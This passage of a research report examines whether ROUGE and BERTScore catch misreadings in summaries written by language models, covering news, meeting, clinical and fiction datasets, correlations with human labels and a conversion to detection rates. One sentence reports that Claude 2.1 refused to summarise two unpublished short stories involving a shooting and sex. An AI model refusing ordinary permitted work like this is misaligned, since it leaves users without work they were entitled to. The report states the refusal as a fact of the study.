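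Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, tested sentence order on a larger scale, using summaries of whole books written by a 175-billion-parameter model based on GPT-3. To damage the summaries, which were about 35 sentences long, they shuffled the sentences, repeated half of them, or replaced the whole summary with a list of the names in it followed by the 200 most frequent word pairs from all the summaries, such as "of the" and "then he". They also scored a second human summary of each book for comparison.

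| Text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summary | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 0.51 |
| Sentences shuffled | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 0.51 |
| Half the sentences repeated | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 0.49 |
| Names and frequent word pairs | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 | 0.26 |
| Second human summary | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 0.53 |

Shuffling a summary did not change its ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or BERTScore, although a reader would probably think that the model had not followed the plot. Repetition raised ROUGE-1, probably because common words that appeared twice matched more words in the reference. The list of names and word pairs scored about as well on ROUGE as the real summaries, although it doesn't describe what happens in the book.

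Goyal and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that shuffling and repetition do not hurt either metric. Shuffling lowered ROUGE-L by 1.5 points, while the second human summary beat the model's by only 0.8. Repetition lowered BERTScore by 0.02, the same as the difference between the model's score and the human's. These drops are small in absolute terms, but so are all the differences in the table, including the ones researchers would normally use to rank summarisers.

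BERTScore did better than ROUGE-L on the flight example, where New York and Florida trade places, because a word's vector depends on its context. Giving rare words more weight raised the result only from 0.685 to 0.693, probably because a sentence with swapped roles contains the same rare words as the original.

### Names, numbers and opposites

Adding or dropping "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while hardly changing its words. If the reference is "The committee did not approve the new budget on Friday" and the summary leaves out "not", nine of the reference's ten words match. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.95, and ROUGE-2 is 0.82. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the basic weaknesses of ROUGE, together with low scores for paraphrases and high scores for word salads.

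BERTScore compares meaning to some extent, but it can miss a reversal of meaning. Its vectors come from a language model that learns about words from their contexts, and opposites such as "rise" and "fall" occur in much the same contexts. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested translations of emotional text. When the researchers introduced a single error that distorted the sentiment, BERTScore still averaged 0.85, which they attribute to the similar vectors of antonyms. It gave much lower scores to nonsense translations, and on real translations its average fell consistently as the sentiment got worse, so the problem is mainly with individual errors in otherwise good text.

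Other tests found similar problems. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reviews a test that damaged text in 34 ways, in which BERTScore had difficulty with antonyms and negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes another group's test, which made sentences worse step by step. Metric scores fell for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

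In principle, BERTScore can also miss wrong numbers and names. In one example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. The researchers were searching for changes that BERTScore would miss, so this doesn't show how often it misses wrong numbers. When they turned such examples into general rules and applied them to a whole dataset, BERTScore missed the errors only some of the time. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, cite earlier work that found BERT's representations of numbers imprecise and those of names fragile. Yet in their own tests BERTScore handled errors in names and terminology fairly well, ranking the correct translation first in 85.7% of cases.

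BERTScore's optional weighting could help with names. It multiplies each token's match by −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of references that contain the token, so a rare name counts for more than "the". But "not" is also a common word, so the weighting would make a missing "not" matter even less than it does in the plain average.

### Why correct summaries lose points

A summary that misreads its source can mislead even with a modest score, as long as it scores as well as the correct summaries. Correct summaries lose points for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as paraphrasing, as the laundry example showed. Rudd and colleagues recommend comparing each summary with several well-written references, so that more of the possible wordings get credit.

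Length is another reason. If a summary contains every word of the reference and an equal number of other accurate words, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.5, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.67. A summary that stops halfway through the reference gets the same score, because its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5.

Cachola and colleagues tested how length affects scores, using reference summaries for 50 documents from each of four collections of scientific papers. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to expand or condense each summary without changing its content. ROUGE and BERTScore both fell steadily as the summaries got longer or shorter, and every step changed the score by at least 5%. A metric that measured content would have stayed roughly level. Length is not the only possible cause, because the rewriting also changed the wording and the model may have dropped something important when condensing.

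In another of their tests, ROUGE gave partial summaries higher scores than complete ones. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, because if researchers restore a reference summary sentence by sentence and compare it with the complete version, precision stays at 1 and recall rises, so ROUGE has to rise too. The averages may mix summaries of different lengths, or the summaries may have been compared with a different text. Either way, the result is weak evidence that ROUGE favours incomplete summaries.

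Content that the reference leaves out has the same effect as extra length. If a model reports a study's side effects when the reference covers only its benefits, it loses precision for every word about them. Summaries written by people lose points this way too. In the test on book summaries, a second human summary scored only 0.02 higher on BERTScore and 1.5 points higher on ROUGE-2 than the model's. When a competent summary scores so little above a flawed one, a longer sentence or a different choice of events can easily outweigh a misreading.

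### What BERTScore repairs

BERTScore fixes several of ROUGE's weaknesses. It gives credit for synonyms, and it gave the list of names and word pairs about half the score of a real summary. It also depends less on frequent words. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) tested metrics on image captions with missing words. All the metrics penalised a missing "a" heavily, although losing "people" does more damage to the meaning. But BLEU, which counts shared runs of words much as ROUGE does, fell by 53.8%, while BERTScore fell by 12.9%.

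Hanna and Bojar tried to find the limits of this improvement with German sentences that each had two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. They used one correct translation as the reference, and a metric passed if it scored the other correct one above every wrong one. BERTScore passed 75.5% of the time and BLEU 36.2%. Guessing would have passed about 38% of the time, because most sentences had two wrong translations.

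BERTScore passed every time when the error was a wrongly resolved ambiguous word, which usually produces an obviously different word. It passed only 42.9% of the time, about as often as guessing, when the error was in function words (words like "by", "before" and "unless"). The individual percentages are rough because some categories had very few sentences. But a function word is often the only difference between a correct account and a misreading.

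A second test used faulty machine translations, a corrected version of each made by a person, and an independent translation by a person who had not seen the machine's version. When the independent translation was the reference, BERTScore scored the corrected version above the faulty one in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. Then the researchers made the corrected version the reference. The faulty translation closely resembled it, while the independent one was correct but used different words. BERTScore scored the independent translation above the faulty one in only 44% to 73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. BLEU did so in fewer than 13%.

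A third test used essays by learners of English. On average, BERTScore correctly gave sentences with one to five grammatical errors lower scores than their corrected versions, but only by 0.009 to 0.019. The scores of two correct versions of the same sentence, by different editors, differed by a similar amount, 0.015 to 0.021.

LLM summaries are closer to the setting where BERTScore did well, since the model has not seen the reference and is unlikely to copy its wording. If a model misreads a point that the reference also covers, a corrected version of its summary will probably score slightly higher. But while an independent translation of a sentence has to state the same facts as the corrected translation, a reference summary covers only what its writer chose to include. If the writer left out the misread point, correcting the error adds no matching words.

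## Do the scores fall when annotators find errors?

Adding a single error to a summary usually lowers its ROUGE and BERTScore a little, but differences in wording, length and content can change the scores more. To test whether the scores still reflect errors in real summaries, researchers calculate the correlation coefficient between the scores and the annotators' marks.

### How researchers measure agreement

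A correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of numbers rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and near 0 knowing one is little help in predicting the other. A useful metric correlates negatively with the errors people mark, because faulty summaries should score lower, and positively with their ratings of faithfulness.

Four coefficients are common in this field:

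- Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line when scores are plotted against ratings.
- Spearman's coefficient replaces the scores and ratings with their ranks before doing the same calculation, so one extreme score has less influence.
- Kendall's tau compares summaries in pairs. It takes the share of pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order and subtracts the share that they put in opposite orders.
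- The point-biserial correlation is Pearson's *r* for cases where one of the two measurements is a yes or a no, such as whether a summary contains an error.

Suppose four summaries have ROUGE-L scores of 20, 25, 30 and 45, and annotators find that the source supports 80%, 100%, 90% and 95% of their statements. Pearson's *r* is 0.45 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.40. The scores and the annotations put four of the six pairs in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Small differences in correlation between studies that use different coefficients therefore mean little.

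It matters more whether the data points are summaries or models. A summary-level correlation treats each summary as a point. A system-level correlation first averages each model's scores and ratings. This cancels much of the variation in wording and length, so the correlation is usually higher, as it was for ROUGE in Deutsch and Roth's analysis. Summary-level correlations are the ones needed to tell whether a low score points to a misread document, and all the correlations below are summary-level.

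### From a correlation to a detection rate

A correlation of −0.18 is easier to interpret when converted into the probability that a randomly chosen faulty summary scores lower than a randomly chosen sound one. This probability would be 50% if the metric's scores were unrelated to errors. Zhang and colleagues used the same measure for true and false paraphrases.

The conversion needs some assumptions. Let *p* be the share of summaries that are faulty. Assume that the scores of faulty and sound summaries both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the average faulty summary scores *d* standard deviations below the average sound one. The point-biserial correlation is then

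$$r = -\frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Solving for *d* gives the gap between the two groups, and the gap gives the probability:

$$d = \frac{|r|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-r^2)}}, \qquad P(\text{faulty scores lower}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ(*x*) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *x*. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score.

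If a quarter of the summaries are faulty (*p* = 0.25) and *r* = −0.18, then *d* = |*r*|/√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²)) = 0.18/√(0.1875 × 0.9676) = 0.42. Φ(*d*/√2) is then Φ(0.30) = 0.62, so a faulty summary scores below a sound one 62% of the time. For *r* = −0.40, *d* is 1.01 and the probability is 76%.

An editor might reread only the lowest-scoring quarter of the summaries. The last column of the table below shows how many of those would contain an error.

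| Correlation | Gap *d* | Faulty summary scores below a sound one | Faulty summaries among the lowest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| −0.10 | 0.23 | 57% | 31% |
| −0.18 | 0.42 | 62% | 36% |
| −0.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 51% |
| −0.60 | 1.73 | 89% | 68% |

The editor rereads as many summaries as there are faulty ones, so the last column is also the share of all faulty summaries that the editor catches. At −0.18, the editor catches 36% of them, compared with 25% when choosing at random, and misses 64%.

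The share of faulty summaries affects the correlation even if the gap in scores stays the same. A gap of one standard deviation produces a correlation of −0.45 when half the summaries are faulty, −0.40 when a quarter are, and −0.21 when one in twenty is. Correlations will therefore tend to shrink as models make fewer errors, so a low correlation for a very accurate model partly reflects how few of its summaries are faulty.

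### Meeting summaries, error by error

Few studies report a separate correlation for each type of error. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) does so for meeting summaries. Five models each summarised 35 transcripts from QMSum, a collection of product-design, academic and parliamentary committee meetings, producing 175 summaries. Three of the models, LED, DialogLED and PEGASUS-X, predate chat-style LLMs, and the researchers trained them on other QMSum meetings. The other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Zephyr-7B, LLMs from 2023.

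Four graduate students checked the summaries for eight types of error, answering yes or no for each type and giving a reason. They spent an average of 43 minutes on each sample, and their agreement was about 0.8. Two of the types, "wrong references" and "incorrect reasoning", come close to comprehension failure. A summary has wrong references if it credits a statement or action to the wrong participant or leaves the participant out, and incorrect reasoning if it draws a conclusion the discussion does not support. Another type, "hallucination", covers wrong dates, names and places, as well as events that never took place or are misrepresented.

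Kirstein and colleagues computed point-biserial correlations between each metric's score and the presence of each error, using only the summaries by LED. A negative correlation means that summaries with the error scored lower on average.

| Error | LED summaries with it (of 35) | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 31 | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Structural disorganisation | 20 | −0.41 | −0.26 |
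| Incoherence | 13 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | 3 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Wrong references | 4 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Redundancy | 14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

ROUGE-1 fell noticeably when a summary left something out, and much less when it drew a wrong conclusion. For wrong references and hallucination, neither score moved much, and BERTScore was slightly higher for the faulty summaries. If we apply the conversion with the actual error counts, a summary with incorrect reasoning had a lower ROUGE-1 than one without in about 63% of pairs, and a lower BERTScore in about 54%. For hallucination, the figures are 47% and 44%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

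These correlations are imprecise because they come from 35 summaries. At that sample size, a correlation must be above about 0.33 or below about −0.33 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two in the table are. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.18 runs from about −0.48 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with both a fairly useful signal and no signal. The correlation for wrong references depends on four summaries.

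The −0.40 correlation for missing information has the same weakness in reverse, because 31 of the 35 summaries had the error and only four didn't. It is hardly surprising that so many left something out, since the meetings in the collection average about 9,000 words and their reference summaries about 70.

Kirstein and colleagues also report 80 correlations, from ten rows of metrics and eight types of error. About four of these would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and ten did. Six of the ten concern structural disorganisation. The other four, which include ROUGE-1's −0.40 for missing information, are about as many as chance would produce among the 70 correlations for other types of error. This calculation is rough, because the metrics are similar and so their results are not independent, but it is a reason not to rely on that one number.

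For LED, the students also rated how badly each error damaged the summary, from 1 to 5. If ROUGE-1 responded to missing information, it should be lowest where the omission was worst, but its correlation with severity was 0.07. BERTScore's correlation was −0.25, in the expected direction but not significant. Kirstein and colleagues describe ROUGE as good at penalising omissions, but their own severity ratings give that claim little support.

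A score can fall on faulty summaries without responding to the fault itself. This probably happened with structural disorganisation, where a summary gets the order or logic of the meeting wrong. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, yet its correlation with this error was −0.41. Kirstein and colleagues suggest that disorganised summaries break up sequences of words, which could explain the −0.46 for ROUGE-L but not a drop in ROUGE-1. The disorganised summaries probably had another fault as well, such as covering less of what the reference covers.

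None of this can be checked on the two LLMs in the study, because they made too few of the relevant errors. GPT-3.5 and Zephyr each produced 35 summaries, of which one had incorrect reasoning, three had wrong references, and 34 had missing information. A correlation for incorrect reasoning or missing information would compare 34 summaries with one.

### News summaries

Larger collections of news summaries point the same way, although pre-LLM models wrote almost all of them. Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, asked three judges to check summaries of 100 *New York Times* articles. The summaries came from BART, from two systems that the researchers had built themselves, and from people. The judges looked for three types of error:

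- hallucination, meaning content that the article doesn't contain
- facts given without the context they need, or in the wrong context
- wrongly deleted or substituted subjects, objects or clauses

Of the three types of error, wrong subjects and objects are the closest to a misreading, since they include naming the wrong person as the one who acted. Across these types and the three versions of ROUGE, Pearson's *r* ranged from −0.19 to 0.14. If a quarter of summaries were faulty, a correlation of −0.19 would mean that a faulty summary scored below a sound one about 62% of the time. Summaries with missing context or wrong subjects and objects tended to score lower, while those with hallucinations tended to score slightly higher than those without them.

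Huang and colleagues link the reversed result to the references, whose writers also add things they know. In one example, an article mentions Boston and the human summary says Massachusetts. The judges found hallucinations in 21% of the human summaries, more than in BART's (16%). If a model adds the same background fact as the reference, its ROUGE score rises for a detail that the judges mark as an error. The judges agreed only moderately on the errors, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.57. The study did not test BERTScore. Huang and colleagues had also trained both of their own systems partly to raise ROUGE, which may have weakened any connection between the score and accuracy.

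The references caused the same problem in Maynez and colleagues' BBC data. The Spearman correlation with faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.190 for BERTScore. These correlations are positive because people were rating faithfulness. Roughly three-quarters of the model summaries were unfaithful, so the conversion gives about 63% for both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore.

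The article about the London mayoral election reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination. One model wrote that UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith had been elected mayor, which gets the first name, the party and the event wrong. Its summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while the best of the five systems averaged 38.4 over all 500 articles. Another model correctly wrote that Zac Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the election, and scored 66.7. ROUGE-1 ranked the two summaries correctly, but scores vary so much between articles that someone who saw only the 45.7 would have taken the false summary for a better-than-average one.

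*FFCI* (2020) recalculated these correlations and got the same figures for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but 0.131 instead of 0.190 for BERTScore, possibly because of a different underlying model or layer. Both BERTScore correlations are weak.

The annotators' labels evidently contained information that ROUGE and BERTScore did not capture. Maynez and colleagues also tested a model that judges whether the article entails the summary, and its correlation with the same labels was 0.431, which corresponds to nearly 80% in the conversion. If the labels were unreliable, this model could not have agreed with them so closely either.

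*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reports a larger test, using 2,250 summaries by pre-LLM models. The summaries covered 250 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection and 250 from the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues had used. Three trained crowd workers judged every sentence and named the type of any error they found. At least one error appeared in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the BBC ones.

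That difference can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose a metric gives lower scores to BBC summaries, perhaps because they are only one sentence long. If we pool the two collections, low scores will correlate with errors even if the metric can't detect them, because the BBC summaries have both. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which remove the differences between collections and between models before measuring the remaining correlation. Studies that pool models or datasets without this step can report correlations that are too high.

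With that correction, Pearson's *r* with the workers' judgements was 0.14 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for ROUGE-2 and 0.13 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore's correlation was higher, at 0.24 overall, 0.32 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.15 on the BBC articles. But Pagnoni and colleagues computed BERTScore against the article rather than against the reference, as is usual, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the usual BERTScore would fall when annotators find errors.

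Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, reviewed the earlier literature and found much the same. Several research groups had annotated summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and from older evaluation campaigns, and reported very low correlations between the annotations and metric scores on individual summaries. Metrics that compare vectors, as BERTScore does, were no better than ROUGE. Gehrmann and colleagues add that the confidence intervals in this work are wide, so small differences between metrics should not be taken seriously.

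### How much the labels could be hiding

Even good annotators disagree about errors, and this lowers every correlation above. In *Truth or Error?*, Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020) themselves checked four pre-LLM systems' summaries of 30 news articles. Their agreement on the type of error was 0.44, and they mostly disagreed about whether a sentence contained an error at all.

At least one annotator overlooked 14 misleading sentences. One of these called a woman an education, care and resource provider, when the article used those words for the company she worked for. Because the sentence reads smoothly and uses the article's words, only a close comparison reveals the mistake. A test of comprehension should count this kind of error. In another 20 cases, one annotator found a sentence misleading and the other two accepted it. Lux and colleagues attribute these disagreements to different views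 on how much a summary may change, and sometimes to what the annotators already knew about the subject.

If labelling mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the correlation between the labels and the truth. *STORYSUMM* provides a rough value for that second correlation. Its combined labels identified 60 of 96 story summaries as faulty, and its first procedure found 35 of those 60. The two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.59. Labels of that quality would turn a true correlation of −0.31 into a measured −0.18. A faulty summary scores lower than a faultless one about 70% of the time at −0.31, compared with 62% at −0.18.

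So the scores may be somewhat better at detecting errors than the published correlations suggest, but 70% would still leave many faulty summaries with fairly high scores. Labelling mistakes of this sort only pull a correlation towards zero, so they can't explain why summaries with hallucinations scored slightly higher in the meeting and newspaper studies, though chance might.

### Clinical summaries by GPT-4

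Most of the evidence so far concerns models now too outdated to use for summarising documents, but one medical study tested a stronger model. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies of LLMs working with patient records and found only three that had compared automatic scores with human evaluations. For summaries of clinical text, the review lists a correlation with correctness of 0.16 for ROUGE-L and 0.18 for BERTScore. The original study measured something else, so these figures are not direct evidence of whether the scores detect an LLM's errors.

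The figures come from Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*. They adapted GPT-4 by putting worked examples in its prompt, then had it summarise radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with summaries by medical experts, without knowing which was which. Each physician saw 100 pairs per task and rated, on a five-point scale, which summary contained less false information, which was more complete and which was more concise.

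The expert's summary was also the reference for ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so the metrics measured the similarity of the same two texts that the physicians compared for quality. To correlate the scores with the physicians' preferences, Van Veen and colleagues kept the strength of each preference and ignored its direction. If two summaries are identical, similarity is at its maximum and the preference is zero. As the summaries diverge, similarity should fall and preferences should grow stronger. The researchers reversed the sign of the correlation, so a positive number means that stronger preferences went with lower similarity.

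A correlation of 0.16 therefore means that physicians saw slightly larger differences in correctness between summaries that shared less wording. It doesn't mean that GPT-4's mistakes lowered its score. In one example that Van Veen and colleagues print, the expert confuses left and right in a radiology report and GPT-4 gets it right. If the physicians prefer GPT-4's version in such a case, the mismatch still lowers GPT-4's ROUGE score, and the case counts as agreement between the metric and the physicians.

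Such cases were not rare. Van Veen and colleagues looked for three kinds of false information, and the experts produced more of each than the model did:

| Kind of false information | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted an ambiguous passage | 6% | 9% |
| Changed a fact so that it became wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Invented something the source does not imply | 5% | 12% |

When a GPT-4 summary and an expert's summary disagreed on a fact, the expert was at least as likely as GPT-4 to be wrong. A low score can therefore result from an error in the reference. Van Veen and colleagues conclude that similarity to a reference is not enough to judge whether a model is ready for clinical use, partly because their references contained errors.

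The study's correlations are also small, and Van Veen and colleagues describe them as about 0.2. Du and colleagues overstate the weakness when they write that none of the automatic metrics correlate with human evaluation, since their own table lists weak positive correlations.

There is even less evidence on newer models. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports expert ratings alongside ROUGE and BERTScore results for six open models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. But these are averages for each model, so they can't show whether the faulty summaries were the ones that scored low.

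### Which errors lower the scores

Pagnoni and colleagues sorted errors into three groups, which allows a closer look at what affects the scores. They illustrated the groups with a short text stating that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run trials.

- Frame errors get a single statement wrong: who did it, what they did, or when and where. One example says that the regulator rejected the vaccine. This group includes swapped roles.
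- Discourse errors get the connection between statements wrong. One example says that scientists ran the trials first and sequenced the DNA afterwards. Pronouns that refer to the wrong person also count.
- Unverifiable content can't be checked against the article, either because the article doesn't mention it or because the sentence is too garbled to understand.

The researchers left out one group of errors at a time and measured how the correlation between each metric and the workers' judgements changed. A drop means the metric was responding to that group. For ROUGE-L, the correlation depended mainly on unverifiable content. Leaving out discourse errors made little difference, and leaving out frame errors raised the correlation. The correlation for BERTScore, computed against the article, also depended mainly on unverifiable content, and the metric responded little to frame errors.

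This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that summaries with content from outside the article scored higher on ROUGE. The difference may come from the kind of content the models added. In the BBC data, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of such additions were false. An invented name is unlikely to appear in the reference, so it lowers precision. But a journalist writing the reference might also add a true detail, such as that Boston is in Massachusetts, and the model's addition would then match. Additions in LLM summaries are more often true, so the scores would probably respond to hallucination even less, although none of these studies tested this.

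The results agree more closely on misread roles and relations. Frame errors did not lower ROUGE-L in the FRANK data, and wrong references barely changed either score in the meeting summaries. Incorrect reasoning had a correlation of −0.18 with ROUGE-1 and −0.06 with BERTScore. Only the newspaper study found lower ROUGE scores for wrong subjects and objects, but its category also included subjects and objects that were wrongly deleted, which would reduce overlap for a different reason.

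The scores reflect omissions better than other types of error, though the evidence for this is weaker than the formulas suggest. A summary that leaves out something in the reference loses recall, whatever its wording. In the meeting study, missing information had the strongest correlation with ROUGE-1 of any error that could plausibly affect it. In the clinical study, ROUGE-L tracked differences in completeness slightly better than differences in correctness (0.22 against 0.16), while BERTScore tracked both equally (0.18).

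An omission is weak evidence of a comprehension failure, because a model can leave out a point it processed correctly. A low ROUGE score gives some reason to suspect that a summary omits content from the reference, but much less reason to suspect errors in what it includes.

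## Do the scores register misread motives, subtext and themes in stories?

Short stories often leave their most important events unstated. Readers infer from hints that a character is in love, lying or dead, and a summary that misses the hint can still repeat the surrounding sentences accurately. Fiction is therefore a hard test of comprehension for language models. ROUGE and BERTScore also have difficulty with it, because the text may contain no word for an event that readers have to infer.

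People also find such errors hard to label. In the *STORYSUMM* test, experienced freelancers passed a summary that misrepresented a murder as a search for love. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got around this by asking the stories' writers, who knew best what the stories meant.

### Writers as judges

Nine writers, eight of them with a writing degree, supplied 25 stories of up to about 10,000 tokens that they had never published online. The researchers checked whether the stories were new to the models by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. A small Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in its training data, and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the stories.

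GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-70B, all models from 2023, then summarised each story in about 400 words. The prompt also asked for some analysis. Claude refused to summarise two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, which left 73 summaries.

The writers rated summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 on coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis, which this report calls interpretation. For faithfulness, a 4 meant that everything was correct and a 1 that the summary included incorrect details. For interpretation, a 4 meant that the summary touched on themes or feelings the writer had hoped to communicate, a 3 that its analysis was correct but not very thoughtful, a 2 that its analysis was incorrect, and a 1 that it had no analysis.

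The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. For interpretation, the shares were 56%, 43% and 20%. Seven of the nine writers also marked individual errors, covering 69 summaries:

| What the summary got wrong | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a character felt or thought | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 |
| What a character did | 5 | 6 | 28 | 39 |
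| Why something happened, or what resulted | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Who or what a character is | 2 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Time, place or story world | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Interpretation that the story does not support | 18 | 16 | 70 | 104 |

The writers found as many unsupported interpretations as errors of all the other types in the table combined. Llama probably made so many errors about actions and characters because it could not process the longer stories whole. The researchers had it summarise those stories in parts and then summarise the summaries, and it sometimes merged two characters or split one in two.

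Other errors look more like misreadings. One story ends on a mountain, where the narrator says "The cold settled into me". The writer meant this as the narrator's death, but the summary has the narrator deciding to stay at the summit. In another story, the narrator remarks that a man called Arkady looked nice, and the narrator's cheeks feel warm. Claude misidentified the person the narrator was attracted to, which the researchers attribute to its assuming a heterosexual, monogamous relationship. If they are right, Claude relied on a convention instead of the hints in the story, though the summary misleads readers either way.

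The models also had trouble with unreliable narrators. One narrator says that he wants a "small, normal life" and that his new girlfriend is just like him, because she loves traveling. GPT-4 repeated his claim, reporting that the two share a desire for a simple life, though the story gives readers reason to doubt him. All three models received lower average ratings on the ten stories with unreliable narrators than on the other fifteen, but the differences were small, between 0.15 and 0.40 points.

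### How the scores compare with the writers' ratings

The study had no human-written reference summaries, so Subbiah and colleagues computed ROUGE and BERTScore against the full story. They also asked GPT-4 and Claude to act as judges by answering the same four questions as the writers. These are the Pearson correlations with the writers' ratings:

| Score | Coverage | Faithfulness | Interpretation |
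|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Claude 2.1 as judge | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For faithfulness, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore did about as well as BERTScore computed against news articles did in the FRANK data. The writers gave 73% of the summaries less than full marks. If they had instead judged each summary either faulty or faultless, and found that same 73% faulty, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that a faulty summary scored below a faultless one about two times in three.

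For interpretation, ROUGE was no help, and BERTScore's 0.16 was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a summary can use the story's own words to report events, but needs other words to interpret them. In one example, GPT-4's summary describes a woman called Lucia who loses her eyes to escape her debts, and lists "the commodification of the body" as a theme. A story about this is unlikely to contain the word "commodification". Good and bad interpretations therefore both match few of the story's words.

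Two made-up sentences about the mountain story show how the misreading can even come out ahead:

- The narrator freezes to death at the summit.
- The narrator decides to stay at the summit.

Each sentence has two words that the other lacks. A story that only implies the death probably doesn't contain "death" but may well contain "stay", in which case the wrong sentence has the higher ROUGE-1.

BERTScore will give "financial pressures" some credit if the story mentions debt. But it would give a misreading of the debt about the same credit, which may be why it improved on ROUGE only slightly.

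The rating scale may also have widened the gap. Summaries with no interpretation received the lowest rating, below those with a wrong one. A summary that only recounts the plot can share a lot of wording with the story and still get a 1, which lowers the correlation even though the summary contains no misreading.

The faithfulness correlations may partly reflect differences between the models. On average, 22.5% of the word pairs in GPT-4's summaries also occurred in the story, compared with 19.8% for Claude and 16.3% for Llama. The writers ranked the three models in the same order for faithfulness. The published correlations pool all three models, so ROUGE-2's correlation of 0.28 with faithfulness could come partly from higher scores for GPT-4, which copied most, even if ROUGE-2 doesn't distinguish GPT-4's faithful summaries from its unfaithful ones.

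GPT-4's ratings agreed with the writers' more closely than ROUGE or BERTScore did, but GPT-4 gave full marks for faithfulness to 64% of its own summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 44% of them. Claude gave full marks to 85% of all the summaries, compared with 27% for the writers.

Automatic checkers built to measure faithfulness did no better than GPT-4. Their correlations with the writers' ratings were 0.32 for UniEval, 0.29 for FABLES, 0.20 for MiniCheck and −0.04 for AlignScore. FABLES uses an LLM to check a summary claim by claim. Its scores averaged about 0.99 for each of the three models' summaries, although the writers found Llama's summaries much less faithful than GPT-4's.

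### What 25 stories and three models leave open

With 73 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for BERTScore's correlation with faithfulness runs from about 0.04 to 0.47, and for interpretation from about −0.07 to 0.38. The intervals overlap so much that BERTScore may be equally good or poor at both. ROUGE-2's correlation drops more, from 0.28 for faithfulness to −0.01 for interpretation. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L also drop, but all three scores come from the same summaries, so they are not independent evidence. *Reading Subtext* marks the GPT-4 judge's correlation of 0.21 for interpretation as significant, but the usual two-sided test requires about 0.23 at this sample size.

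The true intervals are probably wider, because the summaries are not independent. Each story has up to three summaries, and four of the writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories. A single strict marker among these four could shift the results.

Only the writer of each story judged its summaries, and a writer may see meanings in a story that no reader could find. An ordinary reader might accept some of the 104 interpretations marked as unsupported, but nobody can tell how many without a second person's ratings.

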